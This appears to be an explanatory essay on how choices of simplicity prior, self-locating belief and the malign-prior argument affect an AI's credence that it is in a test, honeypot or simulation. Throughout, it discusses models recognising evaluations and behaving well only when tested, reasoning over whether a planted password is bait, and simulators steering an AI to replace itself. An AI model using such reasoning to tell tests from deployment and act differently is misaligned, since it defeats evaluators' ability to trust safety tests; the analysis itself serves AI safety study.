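# How the choice of simplicity prior shapes an AI's belief that it is being tested

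## The question, and the tools needed to answer it

A simplicity prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to explanations before seeing any evidence, with simpler explanations getting more. Such priors matter in AI safety testing, where developers put a model in staged situations and watch what it does. These tests are useful only if the model would do the same in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from deployment, can make them less reliable because the model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. If nothing in a test gives it away, the model can rely only on its prior to judge whether the situation is a test.

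Suppose a coding model is asked to repair a broken release script. While reading through the repository, it finds the administrator password for the company's production database in a configuration file, in plain text. The repair doesn't require the password. A careless engineer may have left it there, or an evaluation team may have planted it to see whether the model would use it. The file looks the same either way. If the evaluators have done their work well, the model will find no clues however long it searches, so the probability it gives to "this is a test" has to come from something other than the file.

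A model can be said to have a "probability" or "credence" if it acts as a reasoner with that credence would act. This need not imply an inner life. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode, though nobody thinks the cars had desires.

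### Bayes' rule in bits

A hypothesis, here, is a candidate account of what is producing the model's observations. Its prior is the probability the model gives it before looking. Its likelihood is the probability of seeing what the model in fact sees, supposing the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability the model ends up with. For two rival hypotheses Bayes' rule is simplest as a statement about odds:

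posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood if test ÷ likelihood if real)

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The unit is then the bit, and each bit is a factor of two in the odds, so ten bits correspond to odds of about 1,000 to 1.

Suppose the coding model starts at odds of 1 to 8 that the situation is a test, which is −3 bits. The file is named REAL_ADMIN_PASSWORD. Suppose names like that turn up on 32% of planted files and 1% of genuine ones. The likelihood ratio is 32, so the name is worth +5 bits. The total is +2 bits, or odds of 4 to 1, so the model should now be 80% confident that it is in a test. A more realistic test would leave the model closer to its prior. If the evaluators had copied the file, including its name, from a real repository, the name would be equally likely under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio would be 1, which is worth 0 bits,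 and the model would stay at about 11%.

Finding no clue can also be evidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider a setting in which each input contains either a conclusive clue about whether it is a test or no clue at all. Suppose three quarters of real inputs contain a clue and test inputs never do. An input without one is then four times as likely in a test as in real use, so the absence of a clue is worth +2 bits. If clues are more common in tests, their absence is evidence of real use. Their absence leaves the prior unchanged only if clues are equally common in both.

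Evaluators do the same arithmetic to estimate whether a model is misaligned. In what Kovařík and colleagues call a naïve safety case, a company gives even odds that its model is misaligned, assumes that a misaligned model misbehaves on 1% of inputs, and watches it pass 1,000 tests. The odds of misalignment drop below 1 in 20,000, a gain of about 14.5 bits of evidence. But if a misaligned model would recognise every test and behave well during it, it would be as certain to pass as an aligned one, and the 1,000 passes would provide no evidence about whether the model is aligned. The company therefore has good reason to care what the model believes about its situation.

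### Programs, and how to read 2^-L

A prior over every possible explanation needs a common format for explanations. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed writing each one as a computer program, which is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a machine reads as instructions. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. A hypothesis about the world is then a program that prints the agent's observations, for example by computing some physics and reading off what one camera records.

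The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a tiny programming language built to make such lengths concrete. A 55-bit program in this language prints a string of 65,536 ones, which the compressor gzip needs 344 bits to store. A 167-bit program generates the infinite sequence that marks which numbers are prime. These lengths don't include running time, so the prime-number program counts as 167 bits even though it never finishes.

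Suppose somebody writes a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The chance of producing one particular program of L bits is 2^-L, which is the weight the length-only prior (the Solomonoff or universal prior) gives that program. This lets us measure both simplicity and evidence in bits. If one hypothesis's program is ten bits longer than another's, it starts out about 1,000 times less probable and needs ten bits of evidence in its favor to become equally probable.

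There is a good argument that a head start of this kind does little harm to prediction. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a theorem about predictors that use a weighted average of rival predictors. If each prediction is scored by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, a rival with starting weight 2^-L can never beat the average by more than L bits in total, however long the sequence runs, so the loss from a bad prior is bounded. This guarantee covers predictions, not which hypothesis the predictor favors. If two hypotheses imply exactly the same observations, as "planted password" and "careless engineer" do in a perfect test, the head start is permanent because no data can change their relative weights.

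Program length also depends on the choice of universal machine, and the same gap undermines the usual answer to this worry. The usual answer is that one universal machine can run another's programs if a fixed-length interpreter is put in front of them, so switching machines shifts the complexity of anything by at most a constant. According to Tromp, the universal machine for the language takes 232 bits to write in the language itself, and an interpreter for Brainfuck, another deliberately minimal language, takes 829 bits in a byte-based version of the language.

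As an odds ratio, 829 bits is about 10^249. That is an upper limit, and most of the shift should cancel when two hypotheses share most of their text, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. One hypothesis's lead over another can change by as much as the combined length of the two translation programs, one for each direction. Defenders of the length-only prior reply that users of different machines will converge as data accumulate. Those users will converge on what to expect next, but they may still disagree about whether the password is bait.

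No real AI system can have the length-only prior. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave no more than 50%. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. The length-only prior avoids this limit only because it is uncomputable. It serves as an ideal against which to compare real systems, whose priors must be narrower.

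### What "being tested" can mean

The coding model's suspicion could be about several quite different situations.

The AI might be in a training episode, where the outcome is used to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It might be in a local test, an evaluation that developers or auditors run in the same world where they would deploy the model. A honeypot is a local test with bait, a staged opportunity to misbehave that is made to look real. The term comes from computer security, where Kovařík and colleagues describe an arms race between viruses built to distinguish antivirus companies' decoys from genuine targets and companies that respond with more convincing decoys. The planted password would be a honeypot, while an ordinary benchmark question is a local test without bait. A training episode may or may not contain bait.

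Under the far stranger hypothesis of a nested simulation, the model's whole apparent world, including its physics, the company and the company's engineers, is a computation running inside some other universe.

A prior can easily favour one of these and count against another. A local test and real use have the same laws of physics and the same planetary history, and the company exists in both. They differ only in where in that world the model's observations come from. As programs, the two hypotheses share a description of the world, so that part cancels. This leaves the address, the part of a hypothesis that picks out the agent's observations within the world it describes.

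A nested simulation changes the description of the world as well. The outer universe might have much simpler laws than ours. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a rule one can state in a few lines, can in principle carry out any computation, including a simulation of our physics. So the program for a nested simulation might be shorter than the program for our world taken at face value, even though it would have to run for an extremely long time before it produced a simulated password file. A length-only prior ignores that running time, but a speed prior, which penalises programs for running time as well as length, could make the nested simulation very improbable. A speed prior doesn't penalise a local test in the same way, and might even favour one, since computing a sandbox with a few files takes less work than computing a company full of people. We therefore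 can't infer much about honeypots from an argument that some AI would believe itself to be "in a simulation" until somebody specifies which hypothesis is meant.

### Three things that go by the name "simplicity prior"

The word "prior" causes a similar muddle, because people use "simplicity prior" for at least three things in this debate.

One simplicity prior is the agent's own prior over worlds, which the previous pages discussed. The finished model encounters a password file and compares explanations of it, giving more weight to simpler ones.

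Another kind of simplicity prior is a property of training. A vast number of different networks would fit the same training data, and training ends up with one of them. A learning system's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to others that fit equally well. Sterkenburg notes that every learning algorithm must have some inductive bias, because no method succeeds in all circumstances. People who say that training "has a simplicity prior" usually mean that it tends to find networks that are simple in some sense. This kind of prior favors some networks over others, and it can do so without anything in the process having beliefs about tests. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment with digital organisms in which the researchers wanted to prevent fast replication and checked for it during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except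 those, though none of them had any belief about whether it was being tested.

A model also picks up base rates from its training data. If nine in ten of the stray passwords in that data were planted, a model that predicts well will start at odds of 9 to 1, or a little over 3 bits, in favour of a plant. These odds are a prior in the proper sense, since the model has them before opening the file, but they come from a frequency and need not depend on program length.

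The three can be completely independent of each other. For example, training with a strong preference for compact networks could produce a network that relies on learned frequencies and not at all on the simplicity of worlds. Inferring a claim about one from a claim about another therefore requires an extra argument, which is easy to leave out.

### Which run is this one?

A model that knew everything about the world could still be unsure whether it is being tested, because the world might contain both a staged run and a real one, and the model might not know which one it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes self-locating beliefs as being about one's position in the world, as opposed to what the world is like, and mentions the common image of having the full map but not knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. Self-locating credence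 is the probability one gives to each possible position.

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* has an example very close to the coding model's position. Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The Force has built an exact duplicate of him in a replica battlestation in its laboratory. The duplicate is having the same experiences, including reading the same message, and the Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be exactly 50% confident that he is the duplicate, and so has strong reason to surrender.

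The general principle is that predicaments one cannot tell apart from the inside deserve equal credence, *provided they belong to the same possible world*. Elga insists on the proviso because without it, one would have to think it as likely as not that one is a brain in a vat, which he calls absurd. The principle therefore applies to local tests but not to nested simulations in some other universe. In a scenario from Kovařík and colleagues, a company runs a model on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times. If the model cannot tell any of these runs apart, its credence that it is in a test should be 1 in 11, or log-odds of about −3.3 bits.

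Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty, treating ignorance of the odds as knowledge that they are even. Elga's derivation may also be circular. It uses a coin with a 10% chance of heads and a sleeper, Al, whom the experimenters duplicate. If the coin lands heads, only Al wakes, and if it lands tails, only the duplicate does. Elga holds that whoever wakes should still give heads 10%, and from this he derives an even split between being Al and being the duplicate. But someone who was 90% sure of being Al before waking would take waking as evidence about the coin. "Al and heads" and "duplicate and tails" would have a prior probability of 9% each, so heads would rise to 50%. The 10% answer therefore seems to rely on the even split that Elga wants to derive. For identical runs of a model on identical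 inputs, however, it is hard to see what would justify an uneven split.

Counting gets harder when the number of runs is itself uncertain, as it is whenever a failed test means no deployment. Two rules are in common use:

- The self-sampling assumption: reason as if chance had picked you from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class.
- The self-indication assumption: reason as if chance had picked you from all the observers who might exist, each weighted by the probability that they do.

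Suppose the model gives even prior odds to two worlds. In one, the company runs 1,000 tests and then shelves the model. In the other, 10,000 real uses follow the same tests. If the reference class is these runs, self-sampling keeps the worlds at even odds and treats the model as equally likely to be any run within each, which gives a credence of 6/11, or 55%, that it is in a test. Self-indication also weights each world by its number of runs, which lowers the credence to 1/6, or 17%. The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing the memory of each waking. Philosophers disagree about whether the sleeper's credence in heads on waking should be 1/2 or 1/3. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argues for 1/3, which is also what self-indication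 gives.

A prior over programs bypasses this dispute. A program that prints the agent's observations must locate them in the world it computes, so it has to include their address, which adds bits to its length. If the shortest address for a staged run is three bits longer than the shortest address for a real one, the prior favours the real run's program by 8 to 1, even if the two runs look identical to the agent and each happens exactly once.

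## What a length-only prior says about ordinary tests

The length-only prior gives a program of L bits the weight 2^-L, which is the chance of writing it by coin flips. Its probability for a string x, which could be everything the coding model has read so far, in 0s and 1s, is the chance that a program written this way prints an output beginning with x. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, writes it as a sum:

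M(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over every program p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and a program consists of the bits the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x. Suppose the shortest program for x has 20 bits and the only two others have 23 bits each. Then M(x) is 2^-20 + 2 × 2^-23, or 1.25 × 2^-20, and the shortest program supplies 80% of it. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

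Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, derives the same weights from the seemingly neutral assumption that all programs up to some enormous length are equally likely. Bits added after the end of a program don't change what it does, so a program can have many padded versions that behave identically. A program five bits shorter than another has room for five more bits of padding, so it has 32 times as many versions.

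### The guarantee

M has a property called dominance. For any computable probability distribution μ, there is a positive constant c, which doesn't depend on x, such that M(x) ≥ c × μ(x) for every string x. Let L be the length in bits of a program that uses coin flips to draw a sample from μ. The first L coin flips spell out this program with probability 2^-L, and the program then uses the later flips to print x with probability μ(x). So M(x) is at least 2^-L × μ(x).

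If μ is the true source of the data, dominance ensures that M's total logarithmic loss exceeds μ's by at most L bits, which is the bound Sterkenburg gives for weighted averages in general. Solomonoff also showed, as Schmidhuber reports, that the expected gaps between M's predictions and the true probabilities add up to a finite total over all time. The squared gaps add up to at most about 0.35 × L in expectation. So for a source that takes 100 bits to describe, M's probability for the next bit will be off by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times on average, even in an infinite sequence. Hutter later proved that, for other kinds of loss, M's excess loss grows no faster than the square root of the true predictor's loss. If the source is deterministic, M soon stops making mistakes.

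### Where the guarantee stops

These results are about predicting x. Two programs that print the same observations have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the observations never change their odds. M can therefore meet its bound while giving almost all of its weight to the wrong program.

Two hypotheses can cause trouble even if their predictions eventually differ. A planted password and a forgotten one look the same in the file, but using the forgotten one opens a production database, while using the planted one alerts an evaluator. Until somebody uses the password, the odds stay where the prior put them, and the model has only those odds to predict what will happen. If it gives a test 3% and the situation is a test, it loses about 5 bits. The guarantee allows many losses of that size. A forecaster with a billion predictions ahead can ignore one of them, but the coding model may have only one decision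 that matters.

The model may never find out, either. If it leaves the password alone, it gets no data about what would have happened otherwise, and if it keeps no memory between runs, it can't use what it learned in later ones. Hutter points out a familiar version of this problem in physics, where for every theory we can construct another that fits the past exactly as well but makes different predictions starting next year.

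To see what the prior says about a test that leaves no clues, we need to look inside the programs.

### Laws, starting conditions and address

Hutter argues that a complete theory of the universe must locate the observer as well as describe the initial conditions and how the state evolves. Formally, the theory is a pair of programs. The first, q, prints the entire history of a universe, and the second, s, reads that history and prints what one observer in it sees. Among the pairs that reproduce the observations, we choose the one with the smallest combined length. Hutter uses a video camera as his observer, so the theory doesn't depend on consciousness.

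An extreme example shows why the address has to count toward a theory's length. A tiny program can print the whole numbers in binary, one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. Its output contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. The program is worthless as a theory because the address of that record is about as long as the record itself.

Addresses within our own universe are much shorter. Hutter estimates that picking out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from 7 billion takes another 33. He guesses that a straightforward program for known physics would need about 20,000 bytes, and the shortest one perhaps a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. The full address is 111 bits, less than 1% of the hypothesis.

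For a local test, though, only that 1% matters, because q is the same for a staged run and a real one and cancels from the odds. This assumes that the world contains both kinds of run. If the question is whether anybody planted a password at all, the two hypotheses describe different histories. They differ in the random events that a theory leaves open, which are another item on Hutter's list. He counts each event as the negative logarithm of its probability, so a one-in-eight chance of a plant adds 3 bits. In that case, the length-only prior returns the ordinary base rate.

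### Choosing an observer by program length

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, proposed making self-location part of the same calculation. His proposal, UDASSA, combines the universal distribution (M) with the "absolute self-selection assumption". Under this assumption, as Hal Finney explains in *Summary of UDASSA*, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were picked at random from all that exist. An observer-moment is a slice of experience too short to contain any noticeable change, and M sets the weight of each one in the draw. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) expects most of an observer's weight to come from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer, much like Hutter's q and s. We can apply this to the coding model by treating one run on one input as an observer-moment, without assuming that the model experiences anything.

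Whether the length of the selecting part counts makes a large difference. *possibilities for I and Q*, an early post on the mailing list where these ideas developed, lists several candidate rules. One weights each observer by the prior of its world alone, ignoring the bits needed to locate the observer, so a world with a thousand observers gets a total weight of a thousand times its prior. Another applies the universal prior to the string that represents the observer, so every bit needed to find that string lowers the observer's weight.

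### A million tests and a billion deployments

Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs its model on a million test inputs and a billion real ones, and that the model can't tell any of these runs apart. Elga's rule of equal credence gives a 1 in 1,001 chance that a given run is a test, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose each address describes a class, such as "test runs of this model", and then gives the run's index in that class. A class of N runs needs an index of log2(N) bits. Suppose also that describing the tests takes 205 bits and describing the deployments takes 200.

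| | Tests | Deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the class | 205 bits | 200 bits |
| Index within the class | 19.9 bits | 29.9 bits |
| Address of one run | 224.9 bits | 229.9 bits |
| Relative weight of one run | 31 | 1 |
| Number of runs | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Relative weight of the class | 1 | 32 |

There are a thousand times as many deployments as tests, but each deployment needs ten more bits of index, so the two effects cancel. In general, if the class description has D bits, each of its N runs has weight 2^-D ÷ N, so their total weight is 2^-D regardless of N. The odds therefore depend only on the 5-bit difference between the descriptions, which gives odds of 1 to 32, or a 3% credence in a test. If this were the right way to write addresses, the company couldn't make its model less suspicious by deploying it more widely.

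This scheme gives one test run as much weight as 31 deployment runs, even though all of them are in the same world and look the same from the inside. That contradicts Elga's principle. How much this counts against the scheme depends on how binding the principle is. Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign purely self-locating credences, and that indifference is no exception.

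Some indexes give even stranger results. If a program must also signal where its index ends, small numbers tend to get shorter codes. One standard code for whole numbers, the Elias gamma code, uses 1 bit for the number 1, 3 bits for 2 and 3, 5 bits for 4 through 7, and so on. A model whose prior used this code would be 50% sure that it was the first run in its class and 99.9% sure that it was among the first 1,023, which seems unreasonable.

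A bigger problem with the 3% is that M adds up *all* the programs that print x, including those whose class covers both kinds of run. "Runs of this model" should be shorter than "test runs of this model", because it leaves out a condition. Under the shorter description, all billion or so runs share one index and get equal weight, so the tests get 0.1% of the total. The narrower description can raise that share noticeably only if its extra condition is very short. A condition of k bits adds 2^-k to the tests' weight, compared with 0.001 from counting, so the two are equal when k is about 10, which is barely more than one character of text. If it takes five characters, or 40 bits, to say what makes a run a test, the narrower description adds only about a billionth of what counting provides.

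The answer is the same if an address just states the observer's coordinates in space and time, an option Hutter notes. If we divide the observable universe and its history into cells of one cubic metre and one second, there are about 10^98 cells, and naming one takes about 326 bits. Every run has the same weight, so if non-test runs outnumber tests a thousand to one, the credence in a test is again 0.1%. Strictly speaking, this method counts occupied cells, so a run that lasts twice as long or fills two server racks counts twice.

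The raw addresses of a billion deployments have a combined weight of about 2^-296, so a class description has to be shorter than 296 bits, or 37 characters, to outweigh them. That is very little room, because the program has only physics to work with at this stage and would have to define "model" and "request" in terms of particles and fields. Some short rule might pick out the right runs by accident, and nobody can rule this out, but my guess is that raw or nearly raw addresses contribute the most weight.

 

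Either way, under the length-only prior, an AI's credence that it is in a local test is roughly the share of its runs that are tests.

### When a test decides whether there is a deployment

Raw positions and shared indexes start to give different answers when the number of runs is uncertain. Take the two equally likely worlds from before, one with 1,000 tests and no deployment, the other with 10,000 real uses as well. With raw positions, every possible run has equal weight, which gives the self-indication answer of 17%. With one class and an index, the runs in each world share a fixed total weight, so the larger world gets no extra weight and the credence is the self-sampling answer of 55%. A prior over programs therefore doesn't avoid the dispute between these rules, because the answer depends on which addresses are shortest.

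People who discuss UDASSA disagree about this. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* argues for counting observers. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, the presumptuous philosopher declares one theory of the cosmos a trillion times likelier than another because it predicts a trillion times as many observers. According to the post, Solomonoff induction makes the larger universe only a few times as likely as the smaller one.

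*Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty* argues that counting can be restored because the same address can be written in several ways. Suppose there is one waking after heads, on Monday, and two after tails, on Monday and Tuesday. (The post swaps heads and tails.) "Heads" is enough to identify one waking, and "Tuesday" another. The Monday waking after tails needs both facts, so its description is one bit longer, but it has two versions: "Monday, tails" and "tails, Monday". The post concludes that all three wakings have equal weight, which gives heads 1/3. But this leaves out "Monday, heads" and "tails, Tuesday", which are also valid. Including them gives heads 3/8, between the usual answers of 1/3 and 1/2. The post states that its general claim is unproven, and this small case suggests that extra descriptions restore counting only in part.

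Dai himself gave up UDASSA and explained why in 2007, in posts he later collected as *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In his thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 duplicates of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and if you are right he supports your family. The ten outcomes contain 100 copies of you in total, 91 of them in the outcome with a 0, so UDASSA seems to imply 91% confidence in a 0. A commenter replied that specifying which clone you are takes about 6.5 extra bits, which brings the figure back to 10%.

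Dai argues that the credence doesn't matter here. He would guess "not 0" however many copies there were, because that guess supports the family in nine outcomes out of ten. Similarly, for an AI that cares about its effects on the outside world, even a precise credence that it is in a test might not determine what it should do.

### Objections to the calculation

Dai also objected that nothing singles out one universal machine, and Finney relies on the usual reply that switching machines changes the prior by at most a constant factor. That constant could easily outweigh the 5-bit gap between two class descriptions. The 0.1% obtained by counting depends much less on the choice of machine. To change it, a machine would have to shorten the addresses of test runs in particular, and if those runs are at a million scattered positions, it would need something like a built-in list of them.

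A second difficulty is that there is no agreed way to turn observations into a string. Hutter assumes that an observer's experience is a single binary sequence that grows over time. This suits a language model better than a person, since the model's input is already digital, but we still have to decide whether x is the text alone or also includes the model's internal activity. If x is only the text, then it occurs wherever the text is stored, even if no model is running there. If each test prompt sits in a benchmark file on 10,000 laptops, while each customer request exists in one place, the million tests have ten billion locations and the billion deployments have one billion. The credence in a test then rises from 0.1% to 91%.

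Finney faces a version of this problem. He holds that even exact copies add weight, and he concedes that his principle seems to suggest "that you might be a table, or the number 3". He responds by considering only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. For the coding model, the equivalent rule would count only the places where the model is running, which would restore the 0.1%. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow from M, so it has to be assumed separately.

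No program can compute M. Finney replies that we can approximate it, and in a sense we can, by running all programs in parallel, a step at a time, and adding 2^-|p| whenever one of them prints x. The running total climbs towards M(x), but we never know how close it is, because a short program that has printed nothing so far might still print x. The estimated odds between a test and a deployment could therefore keep changing. Schmidhuber suggests a practical substitute, a weighted average of a limited set of predictors, such as 1,000 commercial packages for predicting the stock market. With equal weights, the average loses at most ten bits to the best package. But the credence in a test then depends on which hypotheses somebody chose to include. Dai worried that even with the full prior, an AI built on UDASSA could never come to believe in an uncomputable phenomenon, whatever it observed.

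The programs that matter here are also among the hardest to run. One that simulates the universe from the big bang until it produces a password file would never finish on a real computer. Any real system that tries to approximate M has to drop such programs or replace them with rough models of the world that take less computation, so its credences depend on running time as well as length.

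## Why a length-only prior may favour nested simulations

A local test and real use take place in the same world, so their descriptions are mostly the same, and the length-only prior favours whichever has the shorter address. A nested simulation places the agent in a different universe, so its description has much less in common with the other two. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such simulations probably carry most of the length-only prior's weight whenever somebody uses it for an important decision. If he is right, a coding model that reasoned with this prior would be almost certain that beings in another universe were simulating it to influence its choices.

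Even people who take the argument seriously admit that it sounds absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to say which step fails.

### The argument step by step

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) begins with the many programs that would predict what a person types next. One simulates the person and the room they are in, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and outputs what the person in their simulation types. The prior depends on a program's length and not its running time, so the shortest of these programs gets the most weight, even if it reaches its prediction indirectly.

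The shortest program for a task is often a roundabout one. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter of code ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and run it with a single command. In the same way, the shortest description of our observations might be a description of someone else's universe that contains a simulation of ours.

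For the coding model that finds a password, the argument runs like this:

1. Some very short programs compute universes with simple laws. If they run for long enough, intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes.
2. Some of these beings realise that decision-makers elsewhere may be relying on the length-only prior, and want to influence them.
3. They simulate those decision-makers, including a coding model with a broken release script. They write the model's observations into a part of their own universe that a short program can easily read.
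4. A program that computes their universe and reads that part prints exactly what the coding model sees. It is shorter than the ordinary program because it doesn't need a long address to find one server in one data centre on Earth.

The beings keep their simulation accurate until something important is at stake, then change what happens next. AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives an example in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). In the simulation, something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a different AI, and something horrible happens if it doesn't. An AI that believes the simulation will replace itself, and by the time it learns that the prediction was false, the other AI is in charge.

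Xu argues that a program can predict well and then cheat without containing the plan to cheat, so the cheating need not make it longer. The program contains only the laws of a universe and a starting point, and the inhabitants think of the plan themselves.

### How short is a universe with agents?

Xu uses Conway's Game of Life for a rough estimate. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have fitted its rule into 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest version and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid and 2 bytes for an output rule such as "read this cell every so many steps", for a total of 16 bytes. Xu's range for a universe with agents is 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

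The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. A pattern of ten cells can grow forever, but intelligent life requires much more than endless growth, and 64 cells may be far too few. Timing could also add to the length because agents evolve late. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) credits Abram Demski with the point that a program may need many bits to specify a late moment. Xu notes that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, but this helps only if the agents can guess which of those numbers the program uses or can keep their message going the whole time.

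Xu then compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes with the amount of information in the observations of anyone who uses the length-only prior for an important decision. Those observations imply that they are using it this way and include which universal machine they chose. Xu guesses that they amount to at least a megabyte of raw information, which would leave almost a million bytes for describing a universe whose inhabitants care about this decision.

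Comparing the simulation's program with the raw data makes the argument look much stronger than it is. The simulation's program has to be shorter than the program for the ordinary world, which could be far shorter than the data it prints. Hutter guessed that known physics would take about 16,000 bits (2,000 bytes), plus an address. If the ordinary program also needs a megabyte to specify the chance events in our history, the simulation has to reproduce the same events, so the megabyte lengthens both programs.

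### Would anybody bother?

Christiano's argument requires only a few civilisations to try this. If a civilisation has a 1% chance of trying, its program takes a penalty of about 7 bits, and if the chance is 0.1%, the penalty is 10 bits.

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who answered Christiano point by point, thinks this overstates how likely a civilisation is to act on the motive. He argues that a civilisation that puts 1% of its concern into influencing other universes won't randomly choose, one time in a hundred, to act as if it cared about nothing else. Cohen also sees a strong reason not to falsify the output. If the inhabitants believe that somebody is running their universe because its output has been accurate so far, a false prediction would give that person a reason to stop, so most inhabitants would probably vote to leave the output alone.

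Another reason for doubt is that simulators have to pay for their computers and could spend the money on things they enjoy. Xu answers that working out how others use the prior is largely a fixed cost, which simulators can spread over a great many targets. Wyeth suspects that caring about influence across all mathematically possible universes is a philosophical mistake, in which case advanced civilisations might outgrow it.

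Simulators with opposite goals might also cancel out each other's influence on the AI. Xu suggests that a hundred rival civilisations could avoid this if each acted with a 1% probability. But cancelling affects only what the AI does. If one group of simulators would reward the coding model for using the password and another would punish it, the model has no reason to favour either choice, yet both groups add to its credence that it is in a simulation.

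### Could the simulators know enough?

Cohen's most technical objection concerns the output. The universe unfolds in a machine's working memory, and the machine writes to a separate output tape that it never reads. Nothing in the working memory reveals what appears on the tape. In Cohen's small example, the machine has 80 separate output instructions, and each can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives 3^80 possible rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the universe's inhabitants can't reduce however clever they are. If they tried to send a message through the output, they wouldn't know where it would be read.

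Christiano replied that the civilisation doesn't need to know which output rule applies, because it can send its message in many ways at once and ignore the rules that nobody could control. He illustrated this with made-up numbers. Perhaps one output rule in 2^1000 happens to read a particular camera on Earth, while one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilisation that controlled those events would have a 400-bit advantage over the camera. These numbers aren't evidence, but Christiano is right to compare the two probabilities, because the ordinary hypothesis also needs an output rule, and that rule has to pick out one particular data centre that nobody designed to be easy to find.

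The blogger nostalgebraist questions whether the simulators could know what they are trying to influence. They can influence the length-only prior but can't predict it, because no program can compute it and they live inside a program. For the same reason, they can't simulate anyone who computes it. They can simulate people who use a computable substitute, but a practical substitute has to give answers quickly, so it will favour fast programs. The simulators' own universe, full of irrelevant galaxies, is an extremely slow program, so they can't influence that substitute.

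A close substitute for the real prior also creates a loop, because its programs would include the simulators' own universe. To simulate somebody using it, the simulators would have to simulate themselves, more slowly at each level, and would never catch up with their own present.

One reply is that they can make good guesses without running everything. An adviser on a panel of ten can work out how the government will decide whom to trust without building a copy of it. Nostalgebraist answers that small departures from an ideal sometimes have large effects. For example, an engineer who leaves out the layer of slow air around a wing will get the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is.

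In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that the two standard defences of the length-only prior are in tension. One is that different versions of the prior converge, and the other is that computers can approximate it, but Neth argues that these approximations need not converge. So we can't assume that what holds for the ideal prior also holds for a computable version of it.

The computability objection is weak against the argument as a claim about the ideal prior, because that prior's weights don't depend on whether anyone can compute them. The simulators only have to guess well enough which observations matter. The objection is much stronger against extending the argument to a real AI, which uses something computable. A penalty for running time, even an implicit one, may change the result.

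Another way to avoid the objection is to drop the length-only prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, humanity asks a superintelligent Oracle whether to go to war with an alien civilisation or give in to its demands. The Oracle reasons that civilisations in universes much like ours could use few resources to run millions of short simulations of an Oracle at such a moment, so it is probably in one of them. It estimates that the simulators' values are more likely to resemble the aliens' than ours, so it recommends giving in. Nobody in this story has to compute the length-only prior. The conclusion depends instead on how many simulations there are, and the story assumes that the Oracle is more likely to be in a simulation if there are more of them.

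### How many bits the simulators save

The simulators' universe may have much simpler laws than ours, but this shortens the simulation hypothesis less than it seems to. To print the coding model's observations, the simulators have to simulate our physics out of all the physics they could have simulated. If they choose worlds by something like the length-only prior, picking ours takes about as many bits as describing it directly. The bits for our physics and history therefore appear in both hypotheses and roughly cancel. Wyeth ends up with the same comparison, between the bits needed to describe the simulators' universe and the bits needed to point to one predictor in ours.

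Kosoy explains why that pointer might be so long. In the ordinary hypothesis, it is pure coincidence that the observations come from this AI and not from a clump of dust in space, so the program has to specify that they do. It also needs bridge rules, which translate particles and fields into what the AI sees. These rules cancelled when we compared a test with real use, because they are the same for both, but they don't cancel here, because simulators can write the observations into something as easy to read as electron spins. The simulators also have a reason to choose this AI, because it is about to do something important.

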